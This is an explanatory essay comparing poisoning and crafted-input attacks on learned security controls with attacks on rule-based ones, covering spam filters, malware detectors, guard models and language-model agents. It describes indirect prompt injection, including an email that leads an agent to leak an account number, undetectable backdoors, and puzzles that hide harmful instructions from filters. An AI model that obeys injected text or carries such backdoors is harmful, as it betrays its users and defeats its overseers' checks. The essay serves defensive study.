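# Data poisoning and crafted-input attacks on AI security controls, compared with attacks on rule-based systems

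## How rule-based and learned security controls work, and where each can be attacked

A security control decides whether an input may enter a system or an action may go ahead. Examples include spam filters, malware scanners, firewalls and file permissions. In a rule-based control, people write the conditions for the decision, such as which file types to block or which addresses to refuse. In a learned control, the decision depends on parameters that a training algorithm has fitted to data, usually a large collection of past inputs labeled harmful or harmless. Many spam filters and malware detectors work this way, as do the classifiers that companies use to screen the inputs or outputs of language models, the systems behind chatbots.

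Attackers can defeat a learned control in two broad ways. They can corrupt the data it learns from, which is called data poisoning, or they can craft an input that the trained control will misclassify. Rules also have weak points, so whether learned controls are more exposed than rules, as is often claimed, depends a good deal on the kind of rule being compared.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It separates predictive systems, which output a label or a number, from generative ones, which output text or images. An email gateway, the server that receives a company's incoming mail and decides what to deliver, can use a predictive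 system, a generative one, or neither.

### A gateway made of written rules

SpamAssassin, an open-source filter from the Apache Software Foundation, is an example of a rule-based email gateway. According to its documentation, *Mail::SpamAssassin::Conf*, each rule tests a message's headers or body for a pattern, such as a sender's address that mixes digits with letters. Each match adds or subtracts points, and a message that reaches the default threshold of 5.0 counts as spam. The project considers this default aggressive and suggests 8.0 or 10.0 for an internet provider. It advises anyone who insists on deleting mail automatically to do so only at about 15.0 or above.

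The points come from Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin score file*. With all the filter's components switched on, the rule DEAR_FRIEND adds 2.577 points and UNCLAIMED_MONEY adds 2.427. A message that triggers only these two rules scores 5.004 and counts as spam. If either rule no longer matches, the message gets through.

The maintainers arrived at 2.577 by running the rules over collections of real mail and using a perceptron, a simple learning algorithm that adjusts weights on labelled examples, to find the scores that produced the fewest errors. They aimed for roughly one false alarm in 2,500 legitimate messages. People sometimes overrule the results. In May 2021, a maintainer withdrew the fitted scores of two rules because the test collections held little or no relevant mail and users were reporting false alarms. Because most of its weights were fitted to data, SpamAssassin is partly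 a learned control under the definitions above, even though people wrote its patterns. An attacker who could slip messages into the mail collections could in principle shift its scores. A study that classifies SpamAssassin as rule-based and compares it with a learned control is therefore comparing a hybrid with a more fully learned system.

### Content rules and structural rules

SpamAssassin's patterns, malware signatures and lists of blocked phrases are all content rules, which are meant to recognise bad input by what it looks like. A structural rule limits what can happen whatever the input says. For example, a mail program without permission to run attachments cannot run one, however innocent it looks. Similarly, with a parameterised database query, a program sends the fixed command and the user's text to the database separately, so nothing the user types can become part of the command.

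Content rules are vulnerable to evasion, which means altering a malicious input so that a detector passes it but it still does harm. For most kinds of harm, many harmful inputs fall outside the rule's pattern. Rewording does not help against a structural rule, so the attacker has to find a mistake in the rule, a flaw in the software that enforces it, or a harmful action that the rule permits. For example, an assistant that may forward mail only to colleagues can still forward the payroll to the wrong colleague.

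SpamAssassin contains a small example of the difference. An administrator can list senders whose mail should always pass. One version of the setting trusts the address written in the message, and Apache SpamAssassin advises against it because such addresses are "routinely and easily forged". The recommended version first checks the sender with SPF, by which a domain publishes the servers that may send its mail, or with DKIM, a cryptographic signature. The intention is the same in both cases. In the first the attacker simply types the evidence, while in the second the attacker needs control of an authorised server or a signing key. (This proves only where a message came from. Mail from a hijacked account passes.)

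Structural rules can also constrain a learned component. *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, a 2023 post by Martin R for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends putting a rules-based system on top of a machine-learning model to stop damaging actions even when someone has prompted the model to take them. Rules and learning work together in that arrangement, so which is more exposed matters less than what the model can do once it has failed.

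### A gateway that learns from mail

Suppose the company replaces its patterns with a trained classifier. Engineers collect messages and label them, perhaps using reports from users who click "report spam". They turn each message into features, such as word counts or the age of the sending domain. A training algorithm then searches for parameters that give few errors on those examples, and the engineers test the classifier on mail not used in training. They then deploy it and retrain it at intervals. The advantage of such a detector is that it may catch new attacks for which no signature exists, as Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues (2019) explain in *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning*.

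Apruzzese and colleagues classify attacks on these detectors by when they happen, either during training or once the detector is in use, and by the damage they do. An attack violates integrity if it causes the detector to classify malicious inputs as harmless, and availability if it makes the detector useless, typically by setting off so many false alarms that the defenders have to shut it down and recalibrate it.

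Collection is the obvious stage at which to poison training data, since anyone can send the company mail. An attacker who also controls the labels can mark bad samples as good, which is called label flipping. More often somebody else does the labelling, and the attacker has to use correctly labelled samples, which is called clean-label poisoning. For example, an attacker can pad spam with long runs of ordinary business vocabulary. The messages are correctly labelled as spam, and the classifier starts to treat that vocabulary as a sign of spam. Malware detectors can be poisoned in a similar way. Vassilev and colleagues point out that attackers can submit files to shared threat-intelligence platforms, where antivirus signatures often supply the labels. A detector trained on those labels can therefore learn the mistakes of the rule-based signatures.

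Indiscriminate damage of this kind tends to show up in routine accuracy checks. Targeted poisoning, which changes the decision on a few chosen inputs, is harder to notice. So is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. To exploit a backdoor through the training data, an attacker first adds samples that tie the trigger to the wrong label, then later sends a message containing the trigger. Tests on ordinary mail miss the backdoor because that mail does not contain the trigger. An attacker can also alter the model's parameters directly, which NIST calls model poisoning, for example by offering a tampered model for others to build on.

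Each retraining gives attackers another chance to poison a learned model. A company's normal traffic changes, so engineers have to refresh the model with recent data, and Apruzzese and colleagues note that this necessary upkeep also makes attacks easier. Rule sets go stale too, but a person usually reviews new samples before they lead to new rules. Without that review, rules can be poisoned as well. The first known poisoning attack, which Vassilev and colleagues date to 2006, fed misleading network traffic to a system that automatically generated worm signatures, which are content rules. Exposure to poisoning therefore seems to depend mainly on whether untrusted data can change future decisions without review, and much less on whether those decisions are encoded as signatures or as weights.

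Crafted inputs enter once the classifier is in use. Evasion works much as it does against content rules, except that the attacker pushes an input across a statistical boundary instead of avoiding a written pattern. A malicious program must still run, and a phishing message must still persuade. An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly and still have a valid image, but when researchers apply image methods to network traffic or program files, the result is often something that could not exist. Inputs can also attack availability. Apruzzese and colleagues knew of no such attack on a deployed detector in 2019, but the 2025 taxonomy includes energy-latency attacks, which use inputs that make a model consume far more time and power than usual.

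### A gateway with a language model

In the third version, a language model reads the mail. It might be a guard model, which is a classifier placed before or after another language model to block harmful or manipulative text, or an assistant that summarises messages, files them and drafts replies. In both cases, the operator writes instructions, called a system prompt, the gateway adds the incoming message, and the model receives both as a single text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of these applications' security problems to this shared channel for data and instructions. They compare it with the flaw behind SQL injection, a database attack that parameterised queries prevent.

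Several attacks follow, and they differ in who carries them out:

- A jailbreak is a prompt by which the user gets the model to break its developer's restrictions. An employee who talks the assistant into writing a phishing message has jailbroken it.
- Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker is the user and types the text into the prompt.
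- Indirect prompt injection arrives in content that the model reads, such as a web page or, in this case, an email. The attacker is an outsider, and the user is often the victim.

The term "prompt injection" varies in meaning. Martin R describes it as a user creating an input designed to make a model behave in an unintended way. That description would cover most jailbreaks but leaves out attacks that someone other than the user sends by email. Two published figures for "prompt injection" may therefore cover different kinds of attack.

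An incoming mail gateway mostly faces indirect prompt injection, because it reads messages from strangers. Adding a guard model gives only limited protection. If the guard is itself a language model, it also reads the hostile message, and Vassilev and colleagues caution that guards may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor.

A language model also goes through more training stages than a spam classifier, and each can take in poisoned data. Developers first train the model on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the open web, then adjust it with example answers and people's ratings of its output. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy an expired domain on the list and change what the next developer downloads.

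### The corresponding points in a rule set

Rule sets have a life cycle too, and its stages line up fairly well with those of a learned control.

| Stage | Written content rules | Trained classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where decisions come from | Rule authors: errors, insiders | Samples and labels: poisoning, backdoors | Web text, example answers, human ratings: poisoning, backdoors |
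| Outside supplies | Rule feeds, sender lists | Shared datasets, tampered models | Tampered base models |
| Updating | New rules, usually after review | Retraining on recent traffic | Further training on new data |
| Use | Inputs that miss the pattern | Evasion | Jailbreaks, prompt injection |

External data feeds are the part of a rule-based system most like training data. Apache SpamAssassin, for example, consults outside lists of senders. The top trust level of one list, DNSWL, takes 5 points off a message's spam score, which equals the default threshold for marking a message as spam. An attacker who got a hostile server listed at that level would get the same deduction without changing any rules. The maintainers leave DNSWL off by default because it gives positive answers to DNS servers whose queries it considers abusive.

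Rule-based and learned controls differ most in how easily they can be repaired. A bad list entry affects the senders it covers, and an administrator can read it and delete it. A poisoned sample acts through model parameters that nobody wrote and that every other sample also influences, and it may be very difficult to find in a large dataset. The two kinds of control differ less in their exposure to insiders, since a dishonest rule author and a dishonest data engineer can both do serious harm.

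### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, model design and settings. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but can often submit inputs and observe the results. Such an attacker can still train a substitute model, craft an attack against it, and try the same attack on the real target, where it often also works.

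Apruzzese and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has full knowledge and full control of a security detector. Other defences surround the detector, and an intruder who could already rewrite it would have little need for crafted inputs. This is a fair point about how likely such attacks are, but researchers study white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge, to learn how a defence holds up in the worst case.

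Attackers can normally have detailed knowledge of a rule-based control, which is the worst case for the defender. SpamAssassin's patterns and scores are public, so a spammer can install a copy and test drafts against it repeatedly. The copy lacks only the target company's local changes. Attackers know less about a private classifier, but that is because it is secret, not because it is learned. A guard model whose developer has published its parameters doesn't have this advantage.

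Attacks also differ in how they use knowledge of the defence. A static attack uses a fixed set of known inputs, while an adaptive attacker adjusts the input to the particular defence. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. A blocklist compiled from last year's attacks will reduce that rate to zero for those attacks, but that is little evidence that it will stop next year's. Learned defences have the same problem, and Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of published defences that seemed effective against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones.

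### Error rates and rare attacks

Rule-based and learned detectors can both miss attacks and flag harmless inputs. The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags.

Take 1,000,000 requests of which 100 are attacks, and a detector with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It raises 95 correct alarms. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. In general, if $b$ is the share of attacks among all inputs,

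$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\text{TPR} \cdot b}{\text{TPR} \cdot b + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-b)}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. When $b$ is tiny, the false-positive term swamps everything else. Catching all 100 attacks would barely change the result. To make half the alarms real at the same true-positive rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. Even SpamAssassin's target of 1 in 2,500 would leave around 400 false alarms beside the 95 correct ones.

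This is the base-rate problem. Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that, under reasonable assumptions, it makes the false alarm rate the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. The problem is much milder for spam. If half of the million messages were spam, the same detector would raise 475,000 correct alarms and 5,000 false ones, so nearly 99% of its alarms would be right. A false-positive rate that suits a spam filter can therefore be far too high for a control that looks for rare intrusions, and a defence that stops more attacks by flagging more inputs of every kind may be unusable.

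The true-positive rate also has a weakness, because it averages over the attacks in the test set, while real attackers choose their inputs and can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of evading the detector above, an attacker who made 14 attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. An adaptive attacker who learns from each failure should need fewer attempts.

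## What proofs and formal arguments show

An attack success rate covers only the attacks that were tried. A proof can cover every attack of a given kind, including ones nobody has thought of yet, but it holds only under its assumptions. Several well-known proofs about learned controls assume a far more powerful attacker than a company's mail gateway is likely to face, or a far stranger model than it is likely to use. Some of these proofs also apply to written rules.

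### How much malicious data a learner can tolerate

The basic limit on learning from poisoned data comes from Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, published in 1993. In their model a learning algorithm asks for examples one at a time. Each example is honest with probability $1-\beta$. With probability $\beta$ an adversary chooses it, with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the correct classification, the distribution of the data and the current state of the algorithm. The learner has to reach an error below $\varepsilon$ whatever the distribution is. Kearns and Li prove that no learner can do this unless

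$$\beta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For a 1% error target the limit is 0.99%, and for a 10% target it is about 9.1%.

The proof constructs two situations that produce identical training data. Suppose a company receives four types of message. Type V is always spam and type X is always legitimate. Of types U and W, one is spam and the other is legitimate, and the learner has to work out which. In the first situation, U is spam. The honest spam samples are 900 of type V and 100 of type U, and the attacker adds 100 of type W labelled as spam. In the second situation, W is spam, the honest spam samples are 900 of V and 100 of W, and the attacker adds 100 of U labelled as spam. Both situations give the learner 900 of V, 100 of U and 100 of W, all labelled as spam. The attacker does the same with the legitimate samples. Whatever the learner decides about U and W, it will misclassify a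 tenth of the spam or a tenth of the legitimate mail in at least one of the two situations. The attacker supplies only one sample in eleven, which is $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ for a target error rate $\varepsilon$ of 10%. More data doesn't help, because it arrives in the same proportions.

This argument does not depend on neural networks. It applies equally to a person who writes rules from those samples with no other information, and to a program that generates signatures automatically. Human rule authors have an advantage because they usually do have other information, such as the fact that a hundred of the samples came from a domain registered yesterday.

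The bound is a poor guide to how many samples a typical attack needs, and it can mislead in both directions. Real data seldom contains a category that makes up exactly $\varepsilon$ of the mail and about which nothing else is known. If other features link type U to known spam, the attacker has to outweigh those too, and needs more samples. On the other hand, the bound concerns the overall error rate, and many attackers don't care about that. A filter with a guaranteed error below 1% can still pass every message from one particular fraudster, provided that those messages make up less than 1% of the spam. Planting that one mistake may take far fewer samples than the bound suggests. (Some defences, such as partition voting among models trained on separate slices of the data, therefore aim to protect individual predictions.)

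A learner may still fail when the malicious share is below the bound. Kearns and Li show that it will reach its target with a malicious share under $\varepsilon/4$ if it nearly minimises its disagreements with a large enough sample, but finding such a solution may require an exhaustive search. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that, as the malicious share approaches the bound, the number of examples needed must grow with the inverse square of the remaining gap. Efficient algorithms have tolerated much smaller malicious shares. For linear classifiers whose two classes lie a margin $\gamma$ apart, *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* raised the tolerable share from the order of $\varepsilon\gamma$ to the order of $\varepsilon\gamma\sqrt{\log(1/\gamma)}$. With a 1% target and a margin of 0.01, and ignoring constant factors, the tolerable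 share rises from 0.01% to about 0.02%.

A learner that sees only one class of example can tolerate much less poisoning. Kearns and Li consider a detector that learns a list of conditions that must all hold. If it learns from one class alone, the share of poisoned examples it can tolerate is below $\varepsilon/(n-1)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target error rate and $n$ is the number of conditions it can choose from. With 101 conditions and a 1% target, that limit is 0.01%. Anomaly detectors that train only on normal traffic are in a roughly similar position.

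Random labelling errors do much less harm than errors chosen by an attacker. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy even when nearly half the labels are wrong, if the errors are random. Measuring how well a filter copes with careless labelling therefore tells a company little about how it would cope with an attacker.

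### Why many small changes add up

Crafted inputs have a simple theory in the case of a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each feature $x_i$ of the input by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose an attacker may move each feature by at most $d$. Moving feature $i$ by $\eta_i$ changes the score by $w_i\eta_i$, so the total change satisfies

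$$\left|\sum_i w_i \eta_i\right| \le d \sum_i |w_i|$$

The attacker reaches this maximum by moving every feature by the full $d$, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.05, and $d = 0.1$, each feature shifts the score by only 0.005, but together they shift it by 5. Ten such features would shift it by 0.05.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and their typical total here would be about $0.005 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.16$, roughly a thirtieth of what the attacker achieves. A classifier can therefore do well in tests with noisy inputs and still fail against an attacker who knows the signs of its weights.

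Goodfellow and colleagues published this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Earlier explanations had blamed the high non-linearity of neural networks, but Goodfellow's group showed that a linear model is also vulnerable if its input has enough dimensions. They then applied the argument to deep networks. As *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) recounts, they took the gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each pixel affects the output, and shifted each pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient's sign. These small shifts changed the networks' predictions.

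The same inequality can show that a classifier's decision on an input is safe. If the input scores 8 above the threshold, no change within $d = 0.1$ can bring it lower than 3 above, so the decision stays the same. Exposure therefore depends on how close typical inputs lie to the threshold, relative to the size of the weights. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a corresponding condition for ordinary distance, under which small changes are enough to alter the decision when $|w^\top x|$ is much smaller than the length of $w$.

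The argument leaves much about deep networks unexplained. It assumes that a network behaves almost linearly near a given input, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were less linear in the direction of the gradient-sign attack than in a random direction. Some linear classifiers are also fairly robust, as *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out in a review of rival explanations. One of these explanations is that networks rely on "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the label but that tiny changes can reverse. Researchers have supported this explanation by training working classifiers on adversarial examples alone. Small changes adding up seem to be a sufficient cause in linear models, but at most part of the cause in deep ones.

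SpamAssassin's total is also a weighted sum, and its weights are public. But its features are mostly on or off, so a spammer has to remove whole matches and can't make imperceptible changes to thousands of features. Removing a single match can be enough, as the earlier example of the message scoring 5.004 showed. Attackers often don't need many changes to evade written rules of this kind.

### Backdoors that the buyer cannot find

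The attacker in Kearns and Li's model can only supply data, but in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who does the training. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to build a classifier for loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan.

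The first construction works on any model and uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model checks whether the small details of an input contain a valid signature, and changes its answer if they do. A bank that can only submit applications and read the answers would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored and honest versions differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption much of online commerce also relies on. It doesn't cover a bank that can inspect the model's workings and might notice the signature check.

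The second construction withstands full inspection, but only for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. Training for both starts from random numbers. The dishonest firm runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with those numbers, drawing them from a distribution that carries the backdoor. No efficient test can distinguish them from properly drawn ones, provided that certain mathematical problems are hard. For random Fourier features, these are lattice problems, which cryptographers also rely on. For the hidden-layer network, they are sparse principal component analysis and the related planted clique problem, which involves finding a fully connected group hidden in a random graph. Researchers have studied these problems extensively, but nobody has proved that they are hard.

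Goldwasser and colleagues also draw a consequence for crafted inputs. If a training method produces a perfectly robust classifier, and somebody can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, then there is a second classifier for which every input has an adversarial example close by. No efficient test can tell the two classifiers apart, so a buyer who examines only the finished model cannot reliably establish that it is robust.

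One objection to these results is that they are artificial, because the attacker controls the whole training run and the constructions that withstand inspection cover models much simpler than a modern guard model. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result on these simpler models a proof of concept, and they suspect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would leave detectable traces. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves something close to this for backdoors that enter only through the labels of training examples. Training can install a trigger condition from labelled examples only by learning it from them, so a defender with as many of these examples can learn it by the same procedure. The attacker therefore cannot install a condition that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.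 The attack and the defender's reconstruction of the condition both worked when the secret was a single position in the text, and both stayed at chance when learning the condition amounted to a hard cryptographic problem.

This result offers a company limited reassurance, because the defender needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, and a company that hasn't been attacked may have none. It still distinguishes two threats that people often confuse. A malicious supplier may be able to hide a backdoor that nobody can find, but an outsider who inserts mislabelled samples into the training data cannot give a backdoor this cryptographic protection.

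Malicious suppliers are a danger with ordinary software too. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) describes Thompson's design for a compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program. The compiler detects when it is compiling the login program and adds a secret way in for the compiler's author. When it compiles a new version of itself, it copies this behaviour into the new version. Anyone who reads the login program's source code will find nothing wrong.

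Clients have some remedies that don't require finding the backdoor. A client can supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the supplier ran the agreed algorithm, although this is much harder when the client is also paying for the supplier's expertise. Goldwasser and colleagues show that signature-based backdoors can survive a little further training. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the client knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are, but a supplier who knows about the noise can design the backdoor to withstand it.

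### Prompts that a fast filter cannot catch

Companies that use somebody else's language model often put a filter in front of it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter can work. The proof assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, since otherwise the company might as well use the filter as its model. The filter must also accept ordinary prompts, which excludes one that blocks everything.

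The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are coded messages that the sender can produce quickly but that take a set amount of computation to open. In the classic version, the solver must repeatedly square a number modulo the product of two large primes, and each step needs the result of the one before. The attacker puts a harmful instruction inside a puzzle and hides the puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt. The attacker can do this because a program that writes ordinary prompts makes many random choices between words, and the puzzle can be used to determine those choices. A model built for the purpose recovers the choices, opens the puzzle and obeys the instruction. A filter without enough time to open the puzzle cannot tell this prompt from an innocent one.

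Time-lock puzzles are a fairly demanding assumption. *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) cites a proof that in the random-oracle model, where cryptographers work with an idealised random function, no puzzle can take more parallel time to solve than the total work needed to create it. Useful puzzles therefore need extra mathematical structure, such as that of repeated squaring. Ball and colleagues also give two versions of their result that need weaker assumptions but in which the AI model cooperates with the attacker. If the AI model and the attacker share a secret key, the proof needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. If the attacker uses the AI model's public key, the proof needs public-key encryption. In both versions, every filter that runs in polynomial time fails, even if it is slower than the AI model.

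This construction is also artificial. The theorem proves that such a model exists, but a company has no obvious reason to build one that solves puzzles hidden in word choices. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may show "contrived behavior", but reply that weaknesses that looked contrived have caused real losses before, citing a 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts that took over $60 million. That is a reasonable warning against dismissing the result, but it doesn't show how common such prompts are for the model a company actually uses. The more practical lesson is probably that whenever a model can understand a message its filter cannot, an attacker can exploit the difference, with or without cryptography.

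The theorem covers every sufficiently fast program that judges prompts, so a written list of blocked phrases fails just as a trained guard model does. Ball and colleagues prove a related result for filters that check the model's output, using a definition of harm constructed so that no efficient filter can recognise it. Neither result covers a rule that withholds a tool from the model, because that rule doesn't have to recognise anything as harmful.

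### Prompt injection and SQL injection

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns developers against treating the two attacks as the same problem. SQL injection happens when a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database executes part of that text. A parameterised query prevents this by keeping the command and the text apart. A language model has no equivalent step, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from its prompt. David C concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be.

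A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data, so it offers no guarantee of the kind that a parameterised query gives. This doesn't show that the model will follow every injected instruction, or that no future model could reliably ignore them. An ordinary processor can also hold instructions and data in the same memory. The database software running on it still keeps commands and customers' names apart, because engineers wrote that software to a specification they can check. A model learns from training examples to ignore instructions in an email, and nobody can currently verify that it will do so for every possible email. The argument therefore supports "nobody can guarantee this today" much better than "never", so the word "may" is necessary in David C's conclusion.

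Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to replace that "may" with a proof. Inside a typical model, a word has the same initial numerical representation whoever wrote it. If the representations of trusted and untrusted text overlap, no test on the representations alone can always identify the source. With both sources equally common, the lowest achievable error is

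$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \text{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap at all. For the deeper layers, where the model has taken context into account, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not prove one. They then argue that anyone can phrase or encode a request in endlessly many ways, while training covers a finite number of them, so good behaviour in training guarantees nothing about the rest.

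That last step is correct, but it applies to any system that people have checked only on examples, and the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that an attack exists. In Pant and colleagues' small test, two open models refused all five harmful requests, although the injected text changed the wording of some answers. Their conclusion that perfect prevention is "impossible" inside such models therefore goes further than the proof. The theorem also doesn't apply to designs in which something outside the model decides which tools it may use.

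*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a different impossibility, for wrappers that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. No such wrapper can at once turn similar prompts into similar rewrites, leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every output safe. If a series of safe prompts approaches the edge of the safe region, a wrapper that leaves each of them unchanged must, by continuity, also leave the prompt at the edge unchanged, and that prompt is not strictly safe. The proof is sound for wrappers of this kind, but it doesn't apply to a filter that simply rejects suspicious prompts. The paper lists blocklists, discrete classifiers, output filters and changes to the model itself among the defences that the theorem doesn't cover.

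A better reason for pessimism is that people want language models to read natural language and act on some of it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a database can fix the structure of a query in advance because SQL has a formal grammar, which natural language lacks. If a colleague writes "could we move this to Thursday?", an assistant should probably offer to move the meeting. An assistant that treated every email as inert text would be safe but not very useful. A realistic policy therefore has to find the instructions in the data and decide which of them to follow. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separating instructions from data as an open research problem that may not have a full solution.

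David C's practical advice doesn't depend on how that problem is resolved. He calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends deterministic safeguards that limit what the whole system can do. One proposal he cites would reduce a model's privileges to those of whichever party's text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do directly. An injection may still succeed against the model, but the stranger would gain little from it.

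### A limit on every detector

Content rules have a limit that is older than any of these results. Cohen's 1984 argument supposes that a perfect virus detector exists, one that correctly reports whether any given program infects other programs. Someone could then write a program that runs this detector on itself. If the detector reports a virus, the program does nothing harmful. If the detector reports that the program is clean, it infects other files. The detector is wrong in both cases, so a perfect one cannot exist. *Metamorphism* (2026) restates the result formally and relates it to the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve for all programs.

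Cohen's proof applies to any detector that runs on a computer, whether it is a list of signatures or a neural network. *The Curious Case of Machine Learning In Malware Detection* (2019) accordingly applies the result to learned detectors, and uses it to question the very high accuracy that vendors and some researchers claim. There may be other good reasons to doubt those figures, but the theorem only rules out a detector that is right about every possible program. A detector could fail on Cohen's contradictory program and still catch every virus now in circulation.

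Cohen notes that for any particular virus there is a detector that can catch it, and for any particular detector there is a virus that can evade it. He suggests that defenders might accept false alarms and misses in order to catch many viruses. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, similarly writes that "Impossible doesn't mean hopeless", because defenders can redefine the problem. Bergstra and Ponse (2004), in *A Bypass of Cohen’s Impossibility Result*, did so by replacing virus detection with a form of risk assessment that an algorithm can carry out for a large class of program behaviours. Undecidability therefore gives no reason to prefer written content rules to learned ones, or vice versa.

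### Proofs about structural rules

A structural rule avoids Cohen's problem because it doesn't have to predict what a program will do. An operating system can check each action when the program attempts it. If it never lets one program write to another program's file, it prevents that kind of infection without having to identify viruses. But some legitimate programs need to write to other programs' files. Cohen's example is a compiler that compiles a new version of itself. He thought that prevention might be infeasible wherever people want to share programs widely.

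Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves that a structural rule can stop certain leaks from language-model agents, which are systems that use tools on a person's behalf. He checked the proof with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each logical step. The proof covers agents whose plan is fixed by a trusted component before they read any untrusted text. In one example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number and then reads the email, which contains an instruction to fetch a web address that includes the number. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker learns the number from the request. Once the agent first reads untrusted text, Dongol's rule, which he calls a fence, permanently removes every tool that an injected instruction could use. The model can still try to fetch the address, but a separate monitor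 blocks the request.

The proof assumes that the attacker decides which pieces of text the model treats as instructions and when it obeys them. Dongol compares this agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted text. He shows that anything the attacker can learn from the first agent, it could also learn from the second. This result holds only if each injection causes a single tool call and the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. The attacker may see the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. The proof covers only leaks, so it doesn't address an injection that deletes a file. It also doesn't apply to agents whose model chooses every tool call for itself.

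Small mistakes in the rule can remove the protection. If the agent reads the email and then a secret before giving up its ability to send messages, an injected instruction can send the secret first. Even if the agent gives up that ability after reading the email but before reading the secret, an injected instruction can already have sent any private data that was in memory. Similarly, if Alice approves sending a reply but her approval doesn't specify the text, an injected instruction can use it to send something else. Requiring her to approve the exact text prevents this, although an attacker who can observe the timing of messages may still learn whether the private data matches her reply.

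Restricting an agent's tools also makes it less useful, since an agent that has lost its sending tool can't answer the email it has just read. Dongol points out that a monitor that refuses every call would pass his security test, so developers have to check separately that the agent can still do its job. They also have to make sure that every tool call goes through the monitor. Parameterised queries have the same weakness, because SQL injection becomes possible again if a programmer builds even one command by pasting in a visitor's text.

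## Experiments that poison training data

Kearns and Li proved that if an attacker controls 1% of the training data, no learner can guarantee an overall error below about 1%. Most companies could tolerate that much error. Real filters can do much worse with the same amount of poison, because an attacker can often predict how they learn.

### A spam filter that blocks legitimate mail

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter that learns from labelled mail. They could make it useless with access to only 1% of the training messages. As Mason (2008) explained in *interesting paper*, a message to the filter's mailing list, the attacker loads spam with huge dictionaries, and the filter blocks more legitimate mail after training on it. This is clean-label poisoning, since the messages really are spam.

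A simplified word-counting filter shows why such a small share can be enough. Let $s$ be the share of spam messages that contain a word and $h$ the share of legitimate messages that contain it, and suppose the filter gives the word a spam score of

$$\frac{s}{s+h}$$

The filter has trained on 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones. "Invoice" appears in 20 spam messages and 200 legitimate ones, and "gearbox" in 2 and 20, so both words have a spam score of 9%. An attacker then sends 100 spam messages that contain both words. The score of "invoice" rises to 37% and that of "gearbox" to 83%. "Gearbox" rises more because fewer legitimate messages contain it to offset the poisoned ones. Most words are similarly rare, and a dictionary contains thousands of them.

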